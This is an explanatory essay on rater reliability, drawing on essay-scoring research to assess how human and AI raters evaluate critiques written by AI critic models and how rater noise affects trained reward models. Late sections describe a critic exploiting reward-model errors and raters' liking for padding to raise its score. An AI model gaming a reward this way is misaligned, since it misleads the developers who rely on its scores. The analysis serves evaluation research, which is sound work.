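- In 1960, Anderson had three markers score eight essays by each of 55 students. The quality of the essays fluctuated for 71% of the students, the markers disagreed noticeably about 78%, and both happened for 56%.

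The two problems in Anderson's study occurred together for about 55% of students, almost exactly the rate expected if they were unrelated. Markers therefore don't seem to have disagreed mainly about students whose work was uneven, and solving one problem would probably not have solved the other.

### When the raters agree and the tasks do not

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found an even clearer pattern in practical tests. In one task, schoolchildren used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six sealed boxes. In another, they designed an experiment to find which paper towel held the most water. Trained raters scored the work consistently, but children who did well on one task often did badly on another, so the choice of tasks was the main source of error. The same was true of mathematics tasks and tests of military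 job skills, and the researchers concluded that a reliable measure needs many tasks.

The finding that raters matter little is more likely to hold for checking whether a critique names a known bug than for scoring its overall quality. The person scoring the box task knows what is in each box, just as a rater with a bug description knows what a critique should have found. Readers of the Hawaiian essays had no such answer key, and in their scores, reader effects and noise were more than twice as large as the topic effect.

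It was also unclear how much of the task effect came from the tasks themselves. A child who fails the box task may be weak on circuits, or may have had one bad idea and would succeed the next day. If each child does each task only once, the scores fit both explanations. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel raised this objection in 1997, and Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley re-examined the evidence in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999). They found that some of the variation came from lasting strengths and weaknesses, and some from children doing the same task better on one occasion than another.

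Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) reached a similar result with two tests on electricity, which eighth-grade students took twice, about a month apart. Treating the testing occasion as a source of error changed which sources looked important and lowered the estimated dependability of the scores.

These occasions differ from those in a rater's retest because here the writer's performance changes. A critic model that samples its words at random varies in the same way. It may miss the /safedir_old bug in one run and find it in the next. If a developer collects only one critique per program, they can't tell this chance variation from a real strength or weakness on that program.

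The best remedy depends on the cause of the error. Balancing the types of bug in an evaluation reduces error from a critic's lasting strengths and weaknesses, but not error from luck. Collecting several critiques of the same program reduces error from luck, but a critic that is weak on path-checking bugs will still be weak on them. Adding new programs reduces both kinds of error, so it remains the safest choice when the developer doesn't know which is larger.

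### Rubrics and rater training

Examination boards have tried several ways to make readers more consistent. One is to have them score separate features, such as ideas and grammar, instead of giving one overall mark. Early British comparisons, which Haswell and Elliot summarise, found no clear advantage for this:

| Researchers | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartog and Rhodes, 1936 | Ten teachers marking 75 essays by overall impression and 75 similar essays by separate features | Overall marks had a wider range; feature marks were more lenient |
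| Cast, 1939–40 | Twelve teachers marking 40 compositions by their usual methods | Feature marks were best at separating candidates, with overall impression almost as good |
| Wiseman, 1949 | Overall and feature marking in selection for English grammar schools | Overall impression was better |

Wiseman complained that when he added up marks for separate features, the essay that was obviously best did not always come top. In his county, Devon, four teachers instead read each essay quickly and gave it an overall mark, and the examiners averaged the four marks without trying to resolve disagreements. Because overall marking is fast, an examination board may get more from four quick opinions than from one careful breakdown. Speed is a bigger problem for critiques, because a quick reader will miss false claims that sound plausible.

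Separate scores can still help a developer see why raters prefer a critique. The British results suggest only that adding those scores together doesn't necessarily produce a better overall score.

Rater training has somewhat better support. In Hawaii, readers received sample essays with scores and written reasons for them, and spent the first hour of each three-hour session training. Testing specialists often call such samples anchor papers, because they tie each point on the scale to an example. Diederich observed in 1946 that readers' marks move closer together after they score the same four or five papers and compare results, but that discrepancies remain.

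Agreement was higher in studies where readers had more guidance:

| Study | Guidance | Reliability of one reading of an essay |
|---|---|---|
| Diederich and colleagues | None, by design | 0.31 |
| Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964) | Instructions to judge the essay as a whole | 0.41 |
| Brown | A rubric, sample essays and an hour of training per session | 0.51–0.53 |
| Song and colleagues | Official scoring guidelines, with experienced examination raters | 0.75–0.85 |

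But these studies differed in more than guidance. Students in Hawaii had up to four and a half hours to write and revise two essays, while those in the 1964 study had 20 minutes to write one. The last row covers only two human raters and 30 students. The table is consistent with a substantial benefit from training, but it can't show how large. A better test would randomly assign raters to different amounts of training and have them score the same texts.

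Training also does not guarantee that readers stay consistent. In *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, Coffman and his colleagues analysed 125 papers sampled from a week in which 145 readers scored about 80,000 essays. Reliability was as good as in experiments with fewer than 1,000 papers, so scale in itself did not lower it. On the last day, however, the reliability of a single reading fell to 0.26. Two readings that day would have been about as reliable as one average reading during the week.

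The researchers suspected that readers relaxed as the end approached. The papers they sampled that day may also have been more alike in quality, which would lower reliability even if the readers were just as careful.

Seeded check papers could distinguish these explanations. Supervisors mix papers with agreed scores into the ordinary work without telling readers which ones they are. If readers score those papers less accurately on the last day, the readers have changed. The same method works over longer periods. In Hawaii, the share of students placed in the two lowest courses ranged from 13% to 31% over four years. Brown lists changes in students, teaching, test security and rater behaviour as possible causes but cannot separate their effects. Mixing old essays into each year's scoring would have shown whether readers had changed their standards.

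### Second readings and adjustments for severity

Many examinations use two readers and call in a third if the scores are far apart. In Hawaii, a third reader resolved differences of two or more points on the 0-to-5 scale, which occurred for about 6% of essays. Diederich had expected readers with common standards to need a third reader for one paper in ten or twelve.

These low rates mostly reflect how readers use the scale. The standard deviation of scores in Hawaii was about 0.85 points, so most scores were 2, 3 or 4. If two readers' scores had this same distribution but were unrelated, they would differ by at least two points only about 21% of the time. The 6% rate is compatible with the modest correlation of about 0.5 between readers. A report that only 6% of critique ratings needed adjudication is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are reliable.

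A third reading can correct a serious slip, but it leaves the many one-point differences alone and misses every error that both readers make.

Brown estimates that a student's total score out of 20 would typically vary by 1.26 points if the student took the test again. That estimate only partly allows for the choice of topics, and treating the two topics as a sample of possible topics raises it to about 1.64 points. The university gathered more information about students within one point of a cut-off between courses, whether or not their readers disagreed, because a small error there could change the decision. A developer with a minimum score for releasing a critic could similarly collect extra ratings for critics near the threshold.

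Statistical adjustment can correct for readers who are consistently strict or lenient. Haswell and Elliot describe an early, crude version from 1950, when the testing organisation ETS told readers to use all ten points of a scale, with few papers at either end and most near the middle. This forces readers to have similar averages, which is unfair if one reader happens to get better papers. It can also affect comparisons between scoring methods. Readers who scored separate features had no such rule, so Haswell and Elliot warn that the measured agreement between the two methods may be an artefact.

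The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity instead of forcing it to be equal. For each step up the scale, it assumes that

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − difficulty of step k

Here P_k is the probability of giving score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of giving the score just below it. Suppose raters choose only between "good" and "bad". If an average rater has a 50% chance of calling a critique good, a rater who is one unit stricter has a 27% chance. For a much better critique that the average rater would call good 95% of the time, the stricter rater's chance is 87%. The model accounts for the smaller effect of severity near the end of the scale, so this effect isn't counted as a difference in taste.

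The model works only if raters score some of the same critiques. Otherwise, if one rater scores only critic A and another scores only critic B, a low score for B could mean either that B is worse or that its rater is stricter.

Adjusting for severity doesn't remove differences in taste or random noise. For external reviewers at NeurIPS, removing all differences in leniency would raise the dependability of a single rating only from 0.34 to 0.41. A standard Rasch model assigns each rater one severity for all texts, so it can't correct for a rater who is harsh on some kinds of fault and lenient on others.

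### Whether training narrows the judgment

Some writing scholars object to trying to eliminate disagreement between raters. Edward White, whom Brown quotes, argued that "a difference in judgment is not only not error but is positively valuable". He thought that different readings of a complex text together give a better estimate of its value than unanimity would. If training teaches all readers to concentrate on grammar, they will agree more but ignore much of what makes an essay good.

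An invented example shows how this could happen with critiques. Suppose that a critique's quality is the sum of two unrelated parts, its accuracy and the importance of its points, each with a variance of 1. Untrained raters consider both parts, but their scores contain noise with a variance of 4. Training then teaches them to score accuracy alone and reduces the noise to 0.5:

| | Untrained raters | Trained raters |
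|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rating | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of one rating with true quality | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of a five-rater average with true quality | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Training has doubled the reliability of the ratings, but a single rating is no more valid than before. When five raters' scores are averaged, training has made the result less valid, because averaging removes most of the untrained raters' noise but can't restore the part of quality that the trained raters ignore.

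Developers needn't avoid training, because raters could also learn to judge both parts with less noise, which would improve reliability and validity together. Agreement would be high in either case, so developers need another check. Wiseman argued in 1949 that the real test of an entrance essay was how well children later did at grammar school. For critiques, developers can check whether trained raters more often prefer critiques that find a reference flaw. They can include flaws of different kinds and severity so that raters can't do well by applying a narrow rule.

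White's objection is also harder to accept for some uses, such as placing students, than for others. A student needs one placement, and it should not depend on the reader's school of thought. The Devon method partly addresses both concerns, because readers judge independently and averaging their judgments gives weight to each view.

### Ranking texts by repeated comparison

Comparative judgement avoids scoring scales altogether. A judge reads two essays and chooses the better one, then does the same for other pairs. A statistical model combines many judges' choices into a scale. The data have the same form as critique preference data, and the usual model, called Bradley–Terry, is also common in training reward models:

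P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_a − q_b))

Here q_a and q_b are the two texts' positions on the quality scale. If they are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. A text that is one unit higher has a 73% chance of winning. As in other side-by-side comparisons, the judges' strictness cancels out.

The reliability of the scale depends on how many comparisons each text takes part in. If quality has a standard deviation of one unit and the pairs are random, two judges would agree on about 64% of pairs, similar to the NeurIPS evaluators when ties count as coin flips. Reliability would then be at most roughly 0.64 with 10 comparisons per text, 0.78 with 20 and 0.88 with 40. For 100 texts, 20 comparisons each means 1,000 comparisons in total, since each involves two texts. These figures also assume that different judges make the comparisons, so that individual tastes average out.

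Random pairing wastes some effort on pairs where the winner is obvious. Adaptive pairing is meant to save work by using the results so far to match texts that seem similar in quality. But early results depend partly on luck, and using them to choose later pairs can prevent the resulting errors from being corrected.

Suppose judges compare eight equally good critiques by tossing a coin for every choice. The first round produces four winners and four losers. An adaptive procedure then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. No first-round loser can beat a first-round winner in the second round, so every comparison between the two groups favours the winners. A Bradley–Terry model without further restrictions would estimate that the winners are infinitely better. If the second-round pairs were random, some losers would probably beat winners, which would be evidence against this gap.

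Real procedures use more rounds and usually limit such extreme estimates, but the same mechanism can exaggerate the spread between texts. The usual reliability statistic compares that spread with the estimated error, so an exaggerated spread can make it too high. A safer check is to have two separate groups of judges complete the whole procedure, including the choice of pairs, and correlate the two resulting scales. In the coin-toss example, the correlation would be around zero. Developers who use a reward model's current predictions to choose which critiques people compare next should make the same check.

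Critique preference data also allow fewer comparisons than an essay exam can. If all students write on one topic, raters can compare any two essays, but raters in the CriticGPT work could compare each critique only with the three others of the same program. Developers can still use these data to compare critic models, because the comparisons cover each model's critiques of many programs, but scores for individual critiques are much less certain.

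### Human and AI raters in one analysis

Examiners now use AI models as essay raters too, and Song and colleagues tested them alongside people. Thirty learners of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. The gap was wider for emails than for stories. The following coefficients for emails come from the study's variance estimates:

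| | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one email | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Two raters, one email | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| One rater, two emails | 0.67 | 0.44 |

For both human and AI raters, scoring a second email from each student improved reliability more than adding a second rater. The two human raters agreed well on each email (their scores correlated at 0.85), but one email was still a poor measure of how well the student would write others.

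Combining people and AI made scores more reliable in some cases. One person and two AI models were more reliable than three AI models. For emails, though, one person and one AI model were more reliable than one person and two AI models. The researchers gave each rater equal weight, so adding the second model reduced the person's share of the score from a half to a third. Giving the more reliable rater a larger weight could have avoided the drop in reliability.

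The size of the gap between people and AI is already out of date. The seven AI raters ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and treating them as one group mixes weak models with stronger ones. Gui cites studies in which ChatGPT-3.5 was less reliable than college English teachers and ChatGPT-4 was more reliable. The studies found the same pattern with two versions of DeepSeek. Gui also cites a study of 4,315 essays by Wang and colleagues, which combined generalizability theory with a many-facet Rasch model and found that AI raters were adequate for ranking essays but less reliable for judging them against a fixed standard.

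Reliability also depended on whose writing was assessed. Gui reports that in a 2019 study of automated scoring, a reliability of 0.90 required two topics per genre for most writers but four or five for struggling writers. Enough tasks to evaluate one critic model may therefore be too few for another, especially one whose work is more erratic.

### False claims and less knowledgeable raters

Essay readers differ in emphasis, writers do better on some topics than others, and both vary from day to day. The essay results transfer best to critiques when the problem is this kind of variation, and less well when it is whether a critique is true. The Hawaiian rubric covered thesis and evidence, organisation, grammar, word choice, spelling and punctuation. A reader can judge all of these except the evidence from the page alone. A critique that falsely says a Python function crashes could do well on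 nearly all of them.

Essay readers also usually know more than the writers. The Hawaiian readers were university teachers scoring incoming students, and their hour of training was mainly meant to give them a common standard for qualities they could already recognize. A critique rater who doesn't know how the Python function behaves can't learn that from an hour of sample critiques.

When two essay readers disagree, an examination board can ask a more experienced one. As critic models improve, they will find more faults that no available rater would have found alone, and will sometimes make errors that no available rater can recognise. Developers can still check some claims by running a program or proving that a step in an argument fails, but essay scoring offers no established way to judge claims that nobody can test like this.

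## How many raters and tasks are needed, and what noise does to trained critics

A developer who knows how much each source adds to the error can work out how many ratings to buy. For external reviewers at NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues estimated that leniency varied 0.441 times as much as review quality, and that the residual varied 1.467 times as much. Averaging the scores of k people divides both by k. If the same k people score every review, leniency does not affect the ranking, and the ranking's reliability is

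1 / (1 + 1.467/k)

This reaches 0.80 when k is 4 × 1.467 = 5.9, so each review needs six raters. If the score itself matters, or if different people score different reviews, differences in raters' leniency also count, so k rises to 4 × (1.467 + 0.441) = 7.6 and each review needs eight raters.

| Raters per review | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
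| 3 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The 0.80 target is a convention, and it still leaves plenty of mistakes. If the effects are normally distributed, one rater would order 72% of random pairs of reviews correctly, and the average of six raters would order 85% correctly.

Critiques of a single program may need more than six raters, because the NeurIPS estimate of review quality probably includes some differences between papers. If the reliability of one rating were 0.30 instead of 0.41, reaching 0.80 would take ten raters. Planning from the low end of a pilot estimate is safer. In *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, the reliability of creativity ratings with the chosen number of raters is 0.85 at the best estimate and 0.76 at the lower bound.

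*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) found that the Spearman–Brown formula, using only two ratings per item, closely predicted the reliability of larger panels. In the dataset it studied, 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, while the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. When Wong and Paritosh collected the ratings twice more from new people, the two sets of averages agreed at 0.94. They recommend publishing both the reliability of a single rating, which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the average, which describes the averaged data.

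### More tasks and more people

A developer who wants to know which of two critic models is better does not need an accurate score for any single critique. If every rater scores both critics on each task they see, and raters share the work equally, the error in each critic's average is

σ²(st)/tasks + σ²(sr)/raters + σ²(str,e)/ratings

The three components are the same as in the earlier formula for comparing critics. The number of votes per task is not in the formula, so once the developer has fixed the total number of ratings, only adding tasks or different people can reduce the error.

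The table below uses the invented components from the earlier worked example (0.30, 0.05 and 0.90) and 1,000 ratings per critic. The last column is the smallest gap between two critics' averages that would be statistically significant at the 5% level, calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × error).

| Tasks | Votes per task | Different raters | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.36 |
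| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.11 |

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks scored by AI judges and finds that the number of items limits what such a benchmark can show. It also gives a reason to report the smallest detectable gap alongside a generalizability coefficient. The coefficient depends on the variance between systems, which is very uncertain when only a few systems are compared, while the error terms are estimated from thousands of ratings.

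New tasks can cost more than extra votes, especially if someone has to insert a bug into each program first. If preparing a task costs c_t and having one person rate both critiques costs c_r, the best number of votes per task is

√[(c_t / c_r) × σ²(str,e) / σ²(st)]

With the invented components, this is about 1.7 when preparing a task costs the same as rating it, and about 3.5 when preparing it costs four times as much.

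The best evidence from real ratings comes from machine translation. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems on 181 documents. They sampled thousands of smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study confirmed the significant differences found in the first. For a fixed budget, they recommend rating as many items as possible, once each. They also recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater and dividing the work equally among raters.

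Their agreement figures show why one vote can be enough. For translations into Chinese, the correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems averaged 0.29 on single documents but was 0.85 over all the documents they shared. These translators were few and well trained, so critique raters with stronger personal tastes might produce less stable rankings. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading votes, though it studied emotion labelling. In all 15 simulated comparisons, spreading a budget of votes evenly over items predicted the remaining votes better than concentrating it on some of them, and 14 of the differences were significant.

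Other research seems to recommend the opposite. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that 5 to 10 responses per item were often too few, and that collecting up to 100 per item on fewer items could work better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough to tell two models apart, usually with more than ten per item.

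In these simulations, the better model is the one whose answers are distributed most like people's answers, so a test needs enough votes to show how people split on each item. The simulated models also gave more responses whenever the human panel grew, so part of the benefit of larger panels came from measuring the models better. Many votes per critique make more sense for testing whether a reward model can predict that 60% of raters will prefer one critique than for finding out which critic has the higher average.

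Both kinds of study can underestimate the number of people needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of social media comments in which the same people judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the analysis treated the ratings of different comments as unrelated, 500 were enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but the same test needed 2,500 when the analysis kept each batch's raters together.

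### Correcting a win rate

Random mistakes by raters pull a win rate towards 50%. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons. Suppose CriticGPT's critique is really the better one in a share w of the pairs, and each rater picks the better critique 85% of the time. Then

0.628 = 0.85w + 0.15(1 − w)

w = (0.628 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.68

The 85% is an assumption. It is the accuracy that would produce the 75% agreement that Saunders and colleagues found for critiques of summaries, provided all pairs were equally hard. Nobody has measured it for CriticGPT's raters, and the result depends heavily on it:

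| Assumed accuracy of each rater | True win rate implied by 62.8% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 64% |
| 85% | 68% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 65% | 93% |

The correction also widens the uncertainty. McAleese and colleagues report a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. The 95% interval is roughly 58% to 67%, which becomes 62% to 75% after the correction, even if the 85% is exactly right.

Win rates also depend on how many raters judge each pair. If CriticGPT's true win rate is 68% and raters are right 85% of the time, its measured win rate would be 63% with one rater per pair and 66% with a majority vote of three. Two studies of the same critics could therefore report different win rates only because one collected more votes per pair.

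The correction can be unnecessary if some pairs are harder to judge than others. Raters could also reach 75% agreement by all agreeing on half of the pairs and choosing at random on the rest. CriticGPT would then have to win 75.6% of the clear pairs to win 62.8% overall. If the critiques in the other pairs are equally good, and each of those ties counts as half a win, its true win rate is 0.5 × 0.756 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 62.8%. This matches the measured rate, so correcting it to 68% would introduce an error.

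A shared bias can make the correction go in the wrong direction. Suppose raters like long critiques, and CriticGPT's are usually longer. They recognise the better critique 95% of the time when CriticGPT wrote it but only 75% of the time when a person did. Their accuracy still averages 85% across the two cases, but now

0.628 = 0.95w + 0.25(1 − w)

and w is 0.54. The true advantage is smaller than the reported one, while the standard correction makes it larger. Agreement between raters would be about 78%, close enough to 75% that nobody would notice. A developer should therefore publish the raw win rate and present any corrected figure as a calculation under stated assumptions. Measuring raters' accuracy separately for each critic, on pairs where only one critique names a reference flaw, would provide a better basis for the correction.

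### Choosing a rating procedure

Developers usually prefer comparisons to scores because they expect raters to agree more on which of two texts is better. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of AI answers. They had 33 graduate students score the answers one at a time and, on another occasion, choose the better answer in each pair or call a tie. Two students agreed on the winner, or on a tie, in 59% of direct comparisons and in 54% of comparisons inferred from their separate scores. After correcting for chance, the agreement was almost identical (0.40 and 0.38).

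The result is consistent with the statistical case for comparisons, because the same student scored both answers in a pair, so a student's severity cancelled out in both formats. A developer gets most of the benefit by having the same person judge all critiques of a program, in either format. The formats are still not interchangeable. Students' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, and the pairs that caused strong disagreement mostly differed between formats.

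Asking separate questions is better supported when raters can check the answer to each one. CriticGPT's raters agreed most about whether a critique named a particular bug. But in the British essay studies, adding up marks for separate features did not clearly improve on an overall mark. A reasonable rating form would ask whether the critique names the known bug and whether it makes a false claim, then ask for an overall judgment to cover qualities that the specific questions leave out.

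Showing raters a reference flaw raises agreement but may lead them to undervalue critiques that find a different flaw. It also matters how hard the reference flaw is to find. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that a critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Without this check, the easiest bugs to insert might also be the easiest to find, and most critiques would get full marks.

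Datasets with known flaws save developers from having to insert flaws themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked where each flawed solution goes wrong, or explained the error. The tests measure whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the actual error.

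One set of programming examples is especially useful for testing critique raters because it consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but give the wrong reason. Only raters who check the reasoning would reject them. A developer could mix such arguments into raters' ordinary work and count how many each rater catches.

Known flaws are imperfect references. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical examples as unambiguous and ready to use. In the mathematics set and one of the science sets, a model must identify the first error, so a critique that correctly explains a later one gets no credit. Published examples can also end up in a critic's training data, so a developer would need some private ones.

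Agreement can rise a lot when raters look again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that experts rating machine-written summaries had a kappa of 0.41 in a first round and 0.71 in a second. Some of the gain may reflect shared conventions, as with the experts who discussed critiques of arguments.

### From noisy ratings to a trained critic

McAleese and colleagues suspected that low agreement between raters had harmed the critics they trained without inserted bugs, but those critics also learned from different programs. A more direct test would train one critic on a set of ratings and a second on the same ratings with a random 15% of the preferences reversed. A third could learn from the same ratings with an equal number of preferences reversed, all in favour of the longer critique.

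In theory, the second and third critics should turn out differently. If raters err at random 15% of the time, a critique that should win every comparison wins 85% of them, and one that should win 60% wins 57%. The order does not change, so a reward model with enough data can still learn it. But each label carries less information, so the number of comparisons needed grows roughly by a factor of 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the raters' accuracy. That factor is about 2 at 85% accuracy, 4 at 75% and 11 at 65%.

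The same formula can help a developer decide how to spend a training budget. At 85% accuracy, 3,000 pairs with one vote each are worth about 1,470 perfectly labelled pairs. Collecting three votes on each of 1,000 pairs and keeping only the majority's choice is worth about 770. One vote per pair is therefore better if new pairs are cheap, though the developer still needs some repeated votes to measure the noise.

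A reward model can learn random errors from its training ratings. Once trained, it gives the same critique the same score every time, so a critic can learn to exploit those errors just as it can exploit a bias. More data reduces these errors but does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

Selecting the highest-scoring critique then strengthens the bias. Suppose the real quality of critiques has a standard deviation of 1, and raters' liking for padding adds to their scores an amount that is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a reward model has learned the raters' average scores perfectly and picks the best of 28 independent critiques, its choice is on average 1.80 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.90 standard deviations above the mean in padding. An unbiased reward model's choice would average 2.01 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

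In this example, the selected critiques are still much better than average. Reinforcement learning could have a worse effect because it changes the critic instead of choosing among its existing critiques. Once a critic has found most of the bugs it can find, padding may be the easiest remaining way to raise its score.

Preference labels can also reward bad critiques even when raters make no mistakes. Some reward models write a critique of two answers and then choose between them, and developers often reward them only for the choice. With two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with human ones. When the models chose the right answer, the critique was counted as flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may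 have been sound but based on a reason that the human did not mention.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded two models both for choosing correctly and for making the same main points as a human critique. Both models wrote better critiques and chose more accurately than when they were rewarded for the choice alone. People have written critiques for only a small part of the available data, so another model learned to predict this reward for the rest. Any bias in the human critiques would spread to data that no person has critiqued.

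*EnGRICH* breaks the comparison into smaller parts. One model, which first learned from human critiques, lists the points a good critique should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two of four points correctly, misses one and misstates one, it scores 4/7, or 0.57. Misstating a point therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out. But the formula counts only points on the list, so inventing an additional bug doesn't lower the score.

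Penalising everything outside the list would cause the opposite problem, because a critic would lose marks for finding a real fault that the human had missed. Wang and colleagues also report that models tend to exploit a reward based only on the share of human points covered. Someone has to check the unlisted claims by other means.

### Automatic judges and their human ceiling

AI judges can rate more critiques than people can, but developers usually check the judges against human ratings, and noise in those ratings limits how closely even a perfect judge can match them. Under the square-root rule used for the LMCA benchmark, a judge whose scores equaled the universe scores would correlate with NeurIPS-like ratings at about 0.64 for one rater and 0.90 for the average of six.

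Some studies compare an AI judge with the wrong human benchmark. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. Comparing these figures exaggerates the judge's advantage, because an average of 16 people is much less noisy than one person's scores. By the standard formulas, a single expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, and a perfect judge would reach about 0.87 with the full panel. The judge's 0.715 is still well above the 0.34 expected of a single expert, but nearly all the scores were high, which makes these correlations less certain.

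A judge can agree with individual people more closely than they agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that, on the quality of answers to cultural questions, AI judges correlated with individual people at 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 correlation between people. On two more subjective questions, they reached only 58% and 66% of the human level. When people correlate with each other at 0.474, a perfect judge could correlate with them at up to 0.69, so even the best of these results leaves a lot of room for improvement. On all three questions, the judges agreed more with each other than with people. Agreement among AI models about a critique is therefore weak evidence that people would share their view.

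Nine people rated AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. When people agree this closely, a substantial disagreement between their ratings and an AI judge's is almost certainly due to the judge rather than to noise in the human ratings.

Repeating an AI judgment is an even weaker test than retesting a person. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave exactly the same scores twice, which produced a reliability coefficient of 1.000 and would have done so however bad the scores were. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open models judge three times each whether summaries were consistent with their sources. The models often changed their answers, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. Turning off random sampling would remove these changes,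 but accuracy was slightly lower without sampling than in an average run with it. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

Using different judges matters more than running one judge repeatedly. Messing found that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance in AI ratings, and that further repeats mattered much less. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* combined 11 AI models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and applied them to interviews with 189 people. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while lasting differences between the people explained only 10.5%. The dependability of one model with one set-up was 0.11, and averaging over all the models, wordings and answer formats raised it only to 0.53.

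Much of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. Some models flagged nearly everyone as depressed and others few, even when they ranked people about equally well. Reversing the letters attached to the answer options changed the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Resetting each rater's threshold using 40 people with known questionnaire results raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between raters. Two randomly chosen raters still gave different verdicts on one person in five.

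These were fairly small open models judging interviews, so the method carries over to current judges of critiques but the percentages do not. A developer who requires critics to average 5 out of 7 should recalibrate against critiques that people have already scored whenever the judge or its prompt changes. To rank two critics, it is simpler to have the same judge score both.

Comparing a model's reasons with a checklist of human reasons is a more detailed test than comparing scores. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned people's explanations for preferring one AI answer into lists of three to seven specific points. They asked 19 AI models to choose between the answers and give five reasons. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right answer. The reasons from o3 included that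 the other answer broke the limit and omitted the product's name, and they matched three of the four human points. Those from o3-mini praised emoji and formatting and matched none.

Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points, but this does not mean that 60% of the models' reasons were wrong. A model limited to five reasons cannot match all the points on a list of seven, and it may give a good reason that the human did not think of. The test also did not measure how many of one person's points a second person would match. If a second person would match only half, 40% would be close to human performance.

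The choice of examples also affects that ceiling. For a second test on creative writing, three people labelled each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. This makes the reference labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases. A judge could do well on the remaining examples and still be unreliable when strong critics are close in quality.

A judge can also agree with human raters because it makes the same mistakes. Suppose again that human scores combine real quality with a liking for padding, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and that a large panel has averaged out all other noise. A judge that measures only quality would correlate at 0.89 with the panel, while one that also rewards padding as the panel does would correlate at 1.00. A developer who chose the judge with the higher correlation would choose the worse one. Running the padded-review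 trial on the judge or asking it to rate critiques of solutions with known flaws would expose the problem.
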